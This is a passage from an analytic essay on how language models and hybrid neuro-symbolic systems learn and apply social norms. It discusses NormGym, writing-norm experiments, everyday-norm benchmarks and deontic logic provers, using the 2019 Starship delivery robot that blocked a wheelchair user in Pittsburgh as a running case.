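The human figure doesn't show that an average person would beat Opus 5, because it is based on the best performance on each norm. The researchers used this measure because they only wanted to establish that people can solve the task. Fifty people tried two norms each, which gave about four attempts per norm. If all the norms were equally hard, people who succeeded only 41% of the time would still produce a best-of-four score of 88%, because $1 - 0.59^4 \approx 0.88$.

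The models also differed in which norms they could learn. Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of the café episodes with queue norms and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on norms for sharing out seats, doors and space, with 48.5% against Opus 5's 30.3%. A model's average over all 50 norms is therefore a poor predictor of how it would do with a particular one.

These scores may understate what the best models can do, because companies have since released newer ones. The researchers also capped the models' replies at 4,048 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), which may have cut off some of their reasoning.

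### What the newcomers learned from

To track learning, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol grade each stated belief against the true norm on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these grades and disagreed with 14%. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off short of the true norm. The newcomers kept violating the norm after that, so they still had evidence to learn from.

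The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without sanction. NormGym marks every violation immediately, so one of these moves should have refuted the belief. GPT-5.6 Sol revised it only after one of its own moves brought a sanction.

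People who did the task said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. A care robot that learned like GPT-5.6 Sol would learn what offends residents only by making those mistakes itself.

Some of this weakness may come from the records the researchers gave the models. Each model could consult its last ten steps and up to five older steps that involved a sanction. As the paper describes them, these records include everyone's position but note only the sanctions on the newcomer. An X on another agent appeared only in the picture for that step. At any moment, GPT-5.6 Sol's record would have held about 30 of the 173 moves, with no note that they had gone unpunished. A complete log of sanctions would have made a fairer test of whether models can learn from other agents' mistakes.

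The models also inferred norms that didn't exist. Of the rules in Opus 5's final statements, 43% were neither part of the norm nor implied by it, and another 29% repeated the task instructions. When the norm was a queue that bends to the left, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a prescribed exit route and several areas to keep out of. An imaginary rule lowers the joint success score only if it keeps the newcomer from finishing its errands or causes a violation, so a model can score well while following several. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian learner also inferred norms that didn't exist.

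### Copying the quirks along with the norm

In NormGym, following an imaginary rule usually means taking a short detour. Wynn and colleagues tested what happens when useless behaviour is more burdensome. A newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two established agents for three rounds per question. The established agents follow a writing norm, such as including a lightning symbol, replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal", or using fewer than 30 words. If the newcomer's message violates the norm, the others answer only "No response."

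The newcomer runs on a small model, Gemma-3 4B, and gets more questions right when the others share their reasoning. It has 50 questions to discover the norm, and it mostly watches at first and takes part later. There are 48 norms in all.

A newcomer that kept only a record of its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when a version of Claude Sonnet replaced the small model. The researchers therefore added a "normative module", a second language model that reads earlier discussions and edits the newcomer's draft. This substantially improved norm-following, and they conclude that models need a component of this kind.

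Their comparison doesn't quite establish this. The published instructions for the plain newcomer tell it to re-establish dialogue if others won't engage, but never mention a norm, while the modules' instructions tell the second model to look for a hidden norm or to match the others' way of writing. The plain newcomer may have failed because its prompt didn't tell it to look for a norm, and adding a sentence about norms might have helped. The modules are themselves prompted language models, so the improvement isn't evidence for adding a symbolic reasoner.

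Results varied widely depending on the model inside the module. Gemma 4 31B followed the norm in 68.5% of cases on average, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The most successful module averaged 61.4%. It edited each draft to resemble earlier messages without ever stating the norm. Another module first summarised the norm in words and then applied the summary. It reached 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but only 11.9% with GPT-5 Nano and 5.9% with Qwen3 8B, apparently because a wrong summary led to errors in every edit that relied on it. A hybrid system that turns observations into an explicit rule runs the same risk.

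Some failures had little to do with understanding a norm. When the simplest module used Qwen3 8B, it followed a norm to begin with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but only 1.6% of the time when the word was "zorbax". Norms that required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice, had an average success rate of 17.2% across modules and models, and a model that has learned such a norm can still break it by miscounting.

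The researchers tested whether models could separate norms from habits by giving individual agents quirks that nobody enforced. Modules that followed the norm better generally also copied more quirks. Modules designed to attend to refusals copied somewhat fewer, but still many.

In the version that made copying a disadvantage, the newcomer was limited to 200 words and the other agents had wordy quirks, such as opening every answer with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet had little room left for the answer. Preschool children in earlier research copied fewer pointless actions when copying put them at a disadvantage, but the language models kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

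NormGym gives a more favourable result for a stronger model. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents a harmless habit, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored perfectly on six and did worse on two that forbade using a door. In one, it mistook the pauses for a custom of queueing and giving way. The test probably overstates the model's ability, because it covered only norms the model had already mastered. NormGym's sanctions are also easier to interpret, because a red X points to one move, while "No response" could refer to anything in a 200-word message.

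### Everyday norms that nobody states

Most of the norms that a household robot needs are far more familiar than those of a zigzag queue. For example, someone who asks for "a mug" wants a clean one when serving drinks but a dirty one when washing up. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use such norms to work out which object a speaker means.

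The researchers, most of them at Tufts, wrote 120 short scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object favoured by the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then varied the objects and settings to produce 9,000 scenes, covering seven norms and two conflicts between norms. In one conflict, clearing up a hazard takes priority over clearing up something dirty.

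Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 judged each scene in three forms. The first was a description in plain English. The second added the same facts in formal logical notation, and the third also listed the norms.

| Model | Description only | With formal notation | With notation and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
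| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 45% | 44% | 71% |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack strong knowledge of such norms, perhaps because people rarely write them down. That seems unlikely for GPT-4.1, whose training data must have included many statements that people serve food on clean plates. It probably learned the norm but failed to apply it in a scene where it was relevant. Malle and colleagues treat activating a norm in context as a separate task from learning it, and the test seems to measure mainly activation.

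People also found the requests ambiguous. In the 51 original scenes, they chose only the "correct" object in half of their answers, and chose it along with others in another third. GPT-4.1's 57% therefore isn't far below human performance, although the formats differ. Listing the norms may have helped partly by showing the models which of several reasonable readings the researchers intended.

The formal notation made almost no difference on average, but Llama-3 3B did much worse with it. This isn't evidence against hybrid systems, because the language models received the notation as additional text and no reasoner processed it.

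Models do much better when they are asked directly about a norm. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on 30 short stories and on comic strips of the same stories. In each story someone follows or violates one of five familiar norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Other people may respond with praise, gentle advice or a scolding. The models answered eight questions per story, including what the norm was, whether anyone violated it and whether anyone scolded the violator.

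The models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly for the written stories and 83.58% for the comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% on the stories and 92.5% on the comic strips, and Llama-4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 76.66%. Stronger models now exist, so the difference in accuracy between stories and comic strips may have shrunk.

The scores are less impressive than they appear, since six of the eight questions had yes-or-no answers that were usually the same from story to story. Hardly any of the stories contain praise, for example. A program that always gave the more common answer to each question would score 75% on those six. Two of the paper's authors also decided which answers were correct, though two outsiders who each checked one of the five norms agreed with them almost completely.

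The models had the most trouble with metanorms, which are norms about how to respond to violations. In the metanorm stories, someone scolds both the violator and the bystanders who said nothing. Median accuracy on these stories was 75%, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations. Metanorms govern which behaviour to sanction, and Li and colleagues count learning this as part of normative competence.

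### Whether a reasoner would close the gap

GPT-5.6 Sol applied an arbitrary norm well once it was given the norm in words, and GPT-4.1 did the same with familiar norms. Their main weakness is in learning a norm or applying it unprompted. In both tests the researchers supplied the norm in the prompt, so the results don't show how well a model would follow principles it learned in training.

Li and colleagues tried to teach the missing skill to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, using 33 of the norms for training and keeping 17 for testing. Before training, the model had no joint successes on the 17 test norms. Training it to choose permissible actions raised its joint success rate to 2.0%. The best method, which also trained it to judge whether other agents' actions violated the norm, raised the rate to 13.7%.

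The trained model succeeded in seven of 51 episodes, and the test norms were variants of those in training, such as another shape of queue. It still hardly changed its beliefs when it watched other agents. A larger model might benefit more, but the experiment gives little reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to solve the problem.

An explicit program could have corrected GPT-5.6 Sol's belief about agents from other groups by checking it against a log of moves and sanctions. It would have rejected the belief at the first of the 173 unpunished moves. If the program also had the list of 50 norms, it could have discarded each one that didn't fit the log, because every norm in NormGym is a short formal condition and every sanction is correct.

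Outside NormGym, nobody has such a list. A language model would have to propose the candidate norms, and something would have to translate each one into a condition that the program could check. If the model never proposed a zigzag queue, the program couldn't find it. Checking the log also wouldn't eliminate a nonexistent rule against entering a corner if nobody ever walked there. And when people sanction erratically, a program that discards a norm after one mismatch will discard true norms, so it would need to weigh the evidence by probability, as Oldenburg and Tan's learner does.

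Li and colleagues did not test a hybrid of this kind, so NormGym does not yet show whether one would do better than a language model alone. A fair comparison would give the language model the same complete log and computing budget as the hybrid, and instruct it to check its belief against every entry. If its joint success then came close to the 90.7% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached with knowledge of the norm, a reasoner could add little in the café.

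## What each half contributes and where the combination fails

NormGym marks every violation with a red X, a signal that a machine on a real pavement usually doesn't get. On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue. A delivery robot that Starship Technologies was testing near the campus was waiting to cross from the kerb ramp on the far side. Ackerman writes on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism that the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and that she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green.

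Ackerman wrote on Twitter that the robot had "trapped" her, and less than two hours later the university paused the tests, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship's spokesman apologised, saying that the robots should wait behind the ramp and that a mapping error at that junction had caused the problem. The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident* (2019) reported that the company dropped the apology after watching the robot's video, saying Ackerman had travelled past "without stopping". Ackerman replied that she had moved to one side and got up partly over the sloped edge of the kerb. She said it was irrelevant how long this took, because the robot shouldn't have been there.

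The two sides disagree about how badly the robot obstructed her, but neither of Starship's statements, as the newspaper quotes them, denies that it stood on the ramp. Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, told TribLive that she had once been stuck behind a Starship robot on a kerb ramp for three cycles of the lights. The tests resumed that Friday under human supervision, and CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus* reported that Starship had changed the robots' routes to leave extra space at crossings.

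If Starship's first explanation is right, the robot already had a suitable rule and applied it in the wrong place. Correcting the map would fix that junction, but it wouldn't teach the robot what a ramp is for or make the robot move when it blocks someone elsewhere.

### What each design would need in order to move aside

Nobody has tested the designs in this comparison on the Pittsburgh crossing, so what follows is analysis, not evidence. Every design would need a way to determine that the robot is on a ramp and that someone who can't use the kerb is heading for it. A camera can show a wheelchair, but common-sense inference is needed to work out that its user can't climb the kerb, that the light is about to change, and that the robot could wait a metre away and lose almost nothing.

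The designs differ more in how they would get the norm. Olson and Forbus's learner could take it from one sentence, "you should not stop on a kerb ramp". Without that sentence, its moral axioms might still cover the case, but only if its knowledge base connects a stationary robot with a person who can't get past. Tan and colleagues' ownership robot could start from a shout of "Don't wait there!" and look for conditions that explain it, if it can express "on a ramp" as a condition. GRACE would need an adviser to object and give a reason, such as "a person needs the ramp". In all three cases, the correction might come from the wheelchair user, who would already be in the road.

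Oldenburg and Tan's learner could easily draw the wrong conclusion from watching pedestrians, who often stand on kerb ramps while they wait for a light. They step off when a wheelchair approaches. Because this takes a little effort and brings them no benefit, the learner could infer a duty to give way. But it would have to see this several times, and its list of possible norms would have to include one triggered by an approaching wheelchair. If it saw no wheelchair users for a week, it would have no evidence against waiting on ramps.

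Designers must write the norms for Neufeld and colleagues' reinforcement learners in advance. One norm would forbid stopping on a ramp. A second, called a contrary-to-duty obligation, would require a robot that is on a ramp anyway to get off when somebody needs the ramp. The second norm matters here because the robot was already in the wrong place when Ackerman arrived.

In Arnold and Scheutz's plan, "someone needs this ramp" would be a norm context that can begin and end while the robot stands still. During that context, the robot would have a duty both to wait for the light and to keep the ramp clear. These duties don't conflict, since the robot can wait somewhere else.

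Kwon and colleagues' hybrid, Delphi and a plain language model would probably all label the robot's behavior wrong if given a description of the scene that mentioned the wheelchair. A contractualist formula would compare what Ackerman loses with what the robot loses by moving, and Ackerman's loss is far greater. But something first has to pick this moment out of an afternoon of video as one that needs judging.

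### The designs side by side

| Design | What it learns | What it infers | What passes between the parts | How people correct errors | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Scheutz's four steps | Contexts, norms and actions | Which norms to follow together | Explicit norms | Dispute or restate a norm | Nothing yet |
| Olson and Forbus's learner | Norms from people's statements | Moral verdicts from axioms | Norm frames with intervals | Further statements, except against an axiom | Sentences about etiquette; teachers who reverse every norm |
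| Tan and colleagues' ownership robot | Who is likely to own what | Rules, and owners from corrections | Probabilities of ownership | Forbid an action or state a rule | Simulated blocks; three filmed scenes |
| Oldenburg and Tan's learner | Almost nothing outside the reasoner | Which listed norms hold | No separate learned part | Let it observe more | A simulated world of apple pickers |
| Kwon and colleagues' hybrid | Feature values and, usually, weights | How many people accept an exception | Numbers for each feature | Change a value, a weight or the formula | Survey stories |
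| Delphi-Hybrid | Verdicts and everyday implications | Which verdicts to keep | Labels without confidence | Change a rule or a weight | Difficult public queries; ordinary judgements |
| GRACE | Reasons from an adviser; how to do its job | Permitted types of action | Facts go in, permitted types come out | Object and give a reason | A prototype on a simulated bridge |
| Neufeld and colleagues' ranked norms | Expected reward and violations | Violations, and penalties from a ranking | Violation signals and penalties | Change the ranking or suspend a norm | Small grid worlds; Pac-Man with a looser ranking |
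| Language model alone | Everything | No separate step | Nothing | State the norm in the prompt, or retrain | NormGym; written scenes and stories |

### How each half covers for the other

Nobody can write a rule that recognizes wheelchairs as seen by a two-foot-tall robot, so perception has to be learned. Learning also covers a wide range of situations, as Delphi does for everyday conduct, and designers can use a learned model to find norms they forgot. A hand-written list of pavement norms might omit kerb ramps, but a language model's list of things a delivery robot should avoid would probably include them.

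Inference lets a machine apply one instruction to places that nobody mentioned. If a robot has the general principle that it mustn't hinder people's access, it can derive that it should stay off ramps and shouldn't park in front of a lift or at the door of a low-floor bus. Language models can also generalise from one instruction, but with an explicit rule, people can see how far the machine has extended the instruction and stop it from going further.

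A reasoner can also represent an exception, such as one for an ambulance crew that needs the ramp, along with the reason it applies. It can find conflicts before the robot causes any trouble. Ackerman told The Pitt News that she didn't know whether the robot could wait anywhere without being in the way. A reasoner with the norms for ramps and pavements and the measurements of the corner could work this out in advance, whereas a learned policy would simply stop somewhere. If no spot satisfies both norms, the company needs another route.

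Each half can also check the other. An explicit program can compare a language model's proposed norms with a log of what people did and reject those the model made up, and a language model can identify absurd results of a rule in cases its author never considered. The measured benefit is small so far. Delphi-Hybrid did slightly better than Delphi on difficult queries and slightly worse on ordinary ones.

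### Turning scenes and sentences into logic

A reasoner can't use a picture or a sentence until something turns it into predicates, the terms that make up a formal rule. A rule for the ramp might be

$$\text{on ramp}(x) \wedge \text{needs ramp}(y) \wedge x \neq y \Rightarrow O(x\ \text{moves aside}).$$

The difficult predicate is "needs ramp", which no camera detects directly. It applies to a wheelchair user about to leave the road, and perhaps to someone with a pram, but not to a wheelchair user passing along the pavement. If the perception system offers only the predicate "wheelchair", the robot will move when it needn't and fail to move for someone with a pram who needs the ramp.

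Sentences cause similar trouble. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) studied how often a language model can get an argument verified by a theorem prover, a program that mechanically derives conclusions and checks each step. The study used 103 cases, 47 of them about ethics, mostly medical. Each case has premises, a conclusion, and an explanation linking them. GPT-4o or a DeepSeek model translates all three into logic, and the prover tries to derive the conclusion. If it fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

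The researchers ran every case in four logics. First-order logic, the usual choice, has predicates and quantifiers such as "all" but no operator for duties. KD has such an operator, $O$, and the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted, $O(a) \rightarrow P(a)$. The other two add conditional duties, written $O(a/c)$, meaning that $a$ is obligatory if $c$ holds.

With GPT-4o, the prover found a proof for 39.8% of the cases in first-order logic and 77.7% in KD. With DeepSeek, the figures were 42.7% and 76.7%. The conditional logics fell in between, at 51% to 75%. The gap was widest in the ethics cases, where the success rates with GPT-4o were 12.8% in first-order logic, 76.6% in KD and 83.0% in one of the conditional logics. On ten common-sense cases, first-order logic did better than KD, at 80% to 50%. A household robot would need both ethical and common-sense reasoning, so its designer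 can't just pick the logic with the best average.

Syntax errors explain few of the failures in first-order logic, since their rate with GPT-4o was only 2.9%. Most formulas were well formed but didn't fit together into a proof. In one case, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The explanation is that the fever has left the patient unable to decide, so the refusal is no longer a reason against treating them. In first-order logic, GPT-4o had to write this exception into the rule with an "unless", and the prover still found no proof. Of the four logics, only the more elaborate of the two conditional logics led to a proof.

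Speed is another obstacle. Successful cases took 50 to 109 seconds on average, depending on the logic and the model, which is longer than a walk signal usually lasts. A robot would therefore have to derive most of its conclusions before setting out.

### Valid proofs from wrong translations

The proof in the fever case succeeded because GPT-4o had added to the explanation the claim that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. This claim is plausible, but it answers the moral question that the case was about. The prover established only that the conclusion follows if one accepts the added claim.

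Farjami and colleagues count a case as a success when the prover finds a proof. They did not measure whether the formulas meant the same as the sentences, so a cruder translation could score higher. KD represents a whole action as a single letter, such as $p$ for "you stop the car". The first-order version has to record who does what to whom, and each extra detail can fail to match. Part of KD's lead may come from this. A robot needs the details, because a single letter for "the ramp is clear" doesn't show who has to move.

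Language models also make mistakes when they do the reasoning themselves, which is the main argument for giving that work to a prover. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 640 short problems. In each, the model had to decide whether one statement about duties or permissions follows from another. GPT-4o answered 84.2% correctly without examples and 97.0% after seeing one worked example of each pattern. Without examples, it accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" in only 56.7% of cases, but it always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

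GPT-4o was also more accurate when statements agreed with common sense (94.0%) than when they contradicted it (72.3%), as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". This is a problem for a machine that has to reason about the norms of an unfamiliar community. A theorem prover isn't affected by how reasonable a statement sounds, but for the same reason it won't flag an absurd translation.

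Some of the GPT-4o answers marked as errors also seem sensible. In one problem, GPT-4o had to decide whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". It answered that it doesn't, because "can choose to" suggests that one may also choose not to. Most English speakers would agree, but Ozeki and colleagues mark the answer wrong because they treat "can choose to" as expressing permission. A hybrid system that translated the phrase as $P$ would give a valid one-step proof of the conclusion but leave its user with a false idea of their duty.

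The logic can add errors of its own. From "you must post the letter", standard deontic logic derives "you must post the letter or burn it", a problem known as Ross's paradox. When prompted without examples, GPT-4o accepted inferences of this kind in 60% of cases, and a prover that uses KD accepts all of them. These inferences are harmless as long as the original duty stays in force. But if the reasoner weakened "wait behind the ramp" to "wait behind the ramp or on it" and passed only the weaker duty to a planner, the planner could fulfil it by waiting on the ramp.

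The Pittsburgh robot may also have failed because of a wrong premise. If its map put the ramp in the wrong place, then "the robot is behind the ramp" was false, and the decision to wait there followed correctly from that false premise. A second source for the ramp's location, such as a camera that recognises ramps, would help. The robot could then treat any disagreement between the two sources as a reason to move or to ask.

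Newer language models probably translate better than those in the two studies, but people will still need a way to check the meaning. The frames that Olson and Forbus use make this easier, because someone who taught the machine a norm can read four slots and see that one is wrong, while few people could find an error in a page of formal proof.

### Probabilities and yes-or-no rules

A detector usually produces a probability, while most rules need a fact. Suppose the detector gives a probability of 0.3 that an approaching person needs the ramp. A program that records a fact only above 0.5 will record nothing, and the robot will stay where it is. That is a poor decision, because moving costs so little. Let $p$ be the probability that the person needs the ramp, $c$ the cost of moving, and $d$ the cost of blocking someone who needs it. Moving is better when

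$$p\,d > c, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{d}.$$

If blocking someone is 50 times as bad as moving (an invented figure), the robot should move whenever the probability $p$ that it is blocking someone is above 0.02. The right threshold depends on what the rule is for, so a detector that uses one threshold for every rule will often misjudge when to act.

Thresholds can also create false certainty. Suppose a rule has three independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.8. All three pass the threshold of 0.5, so the reasoner treats the rule's conclusion as certain. But the chance that all three conditions hold is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51.

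Passing the probabilities on avoids both errors. The ownership robot does this for its guesses about owners, but Delphi-Hybrid's solver receives only labels, and GRACE's logic can't represent a classifier's uncertainty. The probabilities must also be accurate, and somebody has to choose $c$ and $d$, which means deciding how much a wheelchair user's safety matters compared with delivering a sandwich on time. Making the norm absolute doesn't avoid that choice. A detector hardly ever reports a probability of exactly zero, so a robot that may never risk blocking anyone could almost never stop near a ramp.

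### Exceptions that nobody listed

Starship's rule was to wait behind the ramp, but the space behind a ramp is often the pavement, where people also need to get past. Heather Tomko, who also uses a wheelchair, told The Pitt News that on the day of Ackerman's encounter she couldn't get around a robot in the middle of the pavement. A robot can follow a norm meant to help wheelchair users and still obstruct them. A designer can add rules for narrow pavements, snow piled behind the ramp, and queues at bus stops, but the list has no obvious end.

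Such cases are dangerous because the machine may not detect a problem. The Spoon's *Starships robots pulled from University of Pittsburgh after accessibility incident* reports that human operators can take over a robot that gets stuck. But a robot waiting for a light isn't stuck and is following its rules, so nothing triggers a call for help.

A language model could look for unlisted exceptions by answering a general question every few seconds, such as whether anyone is worse off because of where the robot is standing. The evidence that it would reliably notice them is mixed. Abrams and colleagues found that models often failed to apply familiar norms until somebody listed them. The models also seemed to have fixed priorities. Those that were better at choosing clean tools for cooking tended to be worse at prioritizing a hazard over something dirty, although this pattern comes from only a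 dozen models.

A designer must also decide what the language model may do when it finds an exception. If it can suspend any rule, the rules no longer constrain it, and anyone who can fool it can switch them off. The designer could let it add caution but not remove it, so it could make the robot move, slow down or call an operator, but not lift a prohibition. This would work on a pavement, where moving aside is nearly always safe, but not for GRACE's therapy assistant, because reporting a patient and keeping silent can both do serious harm.

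### Changing a rule without retraining

Starship corrected its map of the junction within about a day of the complaint and did not mention retraining in its account. Such quick repairs are a large part of the appeal of explicit rules. But a new rule works only if the learned part can already recognise what the rule refers to. Suppose the city asks robots to keep off tactile paving, the textured strips that guide blind pedestrians. Anyone can write that rule in a line, but it will never apply if the detector hasn't learned to distinguish tactile paving from ordinary slabs. Nobody could discover that problem by reading the rule.

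The learned part may also depend on the old rule, as it can for Neufeld and colleagues' merchant after a ban ends. A robot trained under a rule against entering ramps would have had little practice getting off them, so it might be clumsy if given a new duty to clear ramps quickly.

When a pedestrian complains that the robot is in the way, the system has to work out which part of itself to change. It may lack a rule, its map may be wrong, or its detector may have missed a wheelchair. If the detector was at fault and the system adds a rule instead, the rule will be unnecessary and the detector will still miss wheelchairs. The ownership robot uses a crude cut-off to make a similar choice, and GRACE's published example takes the facts as given.
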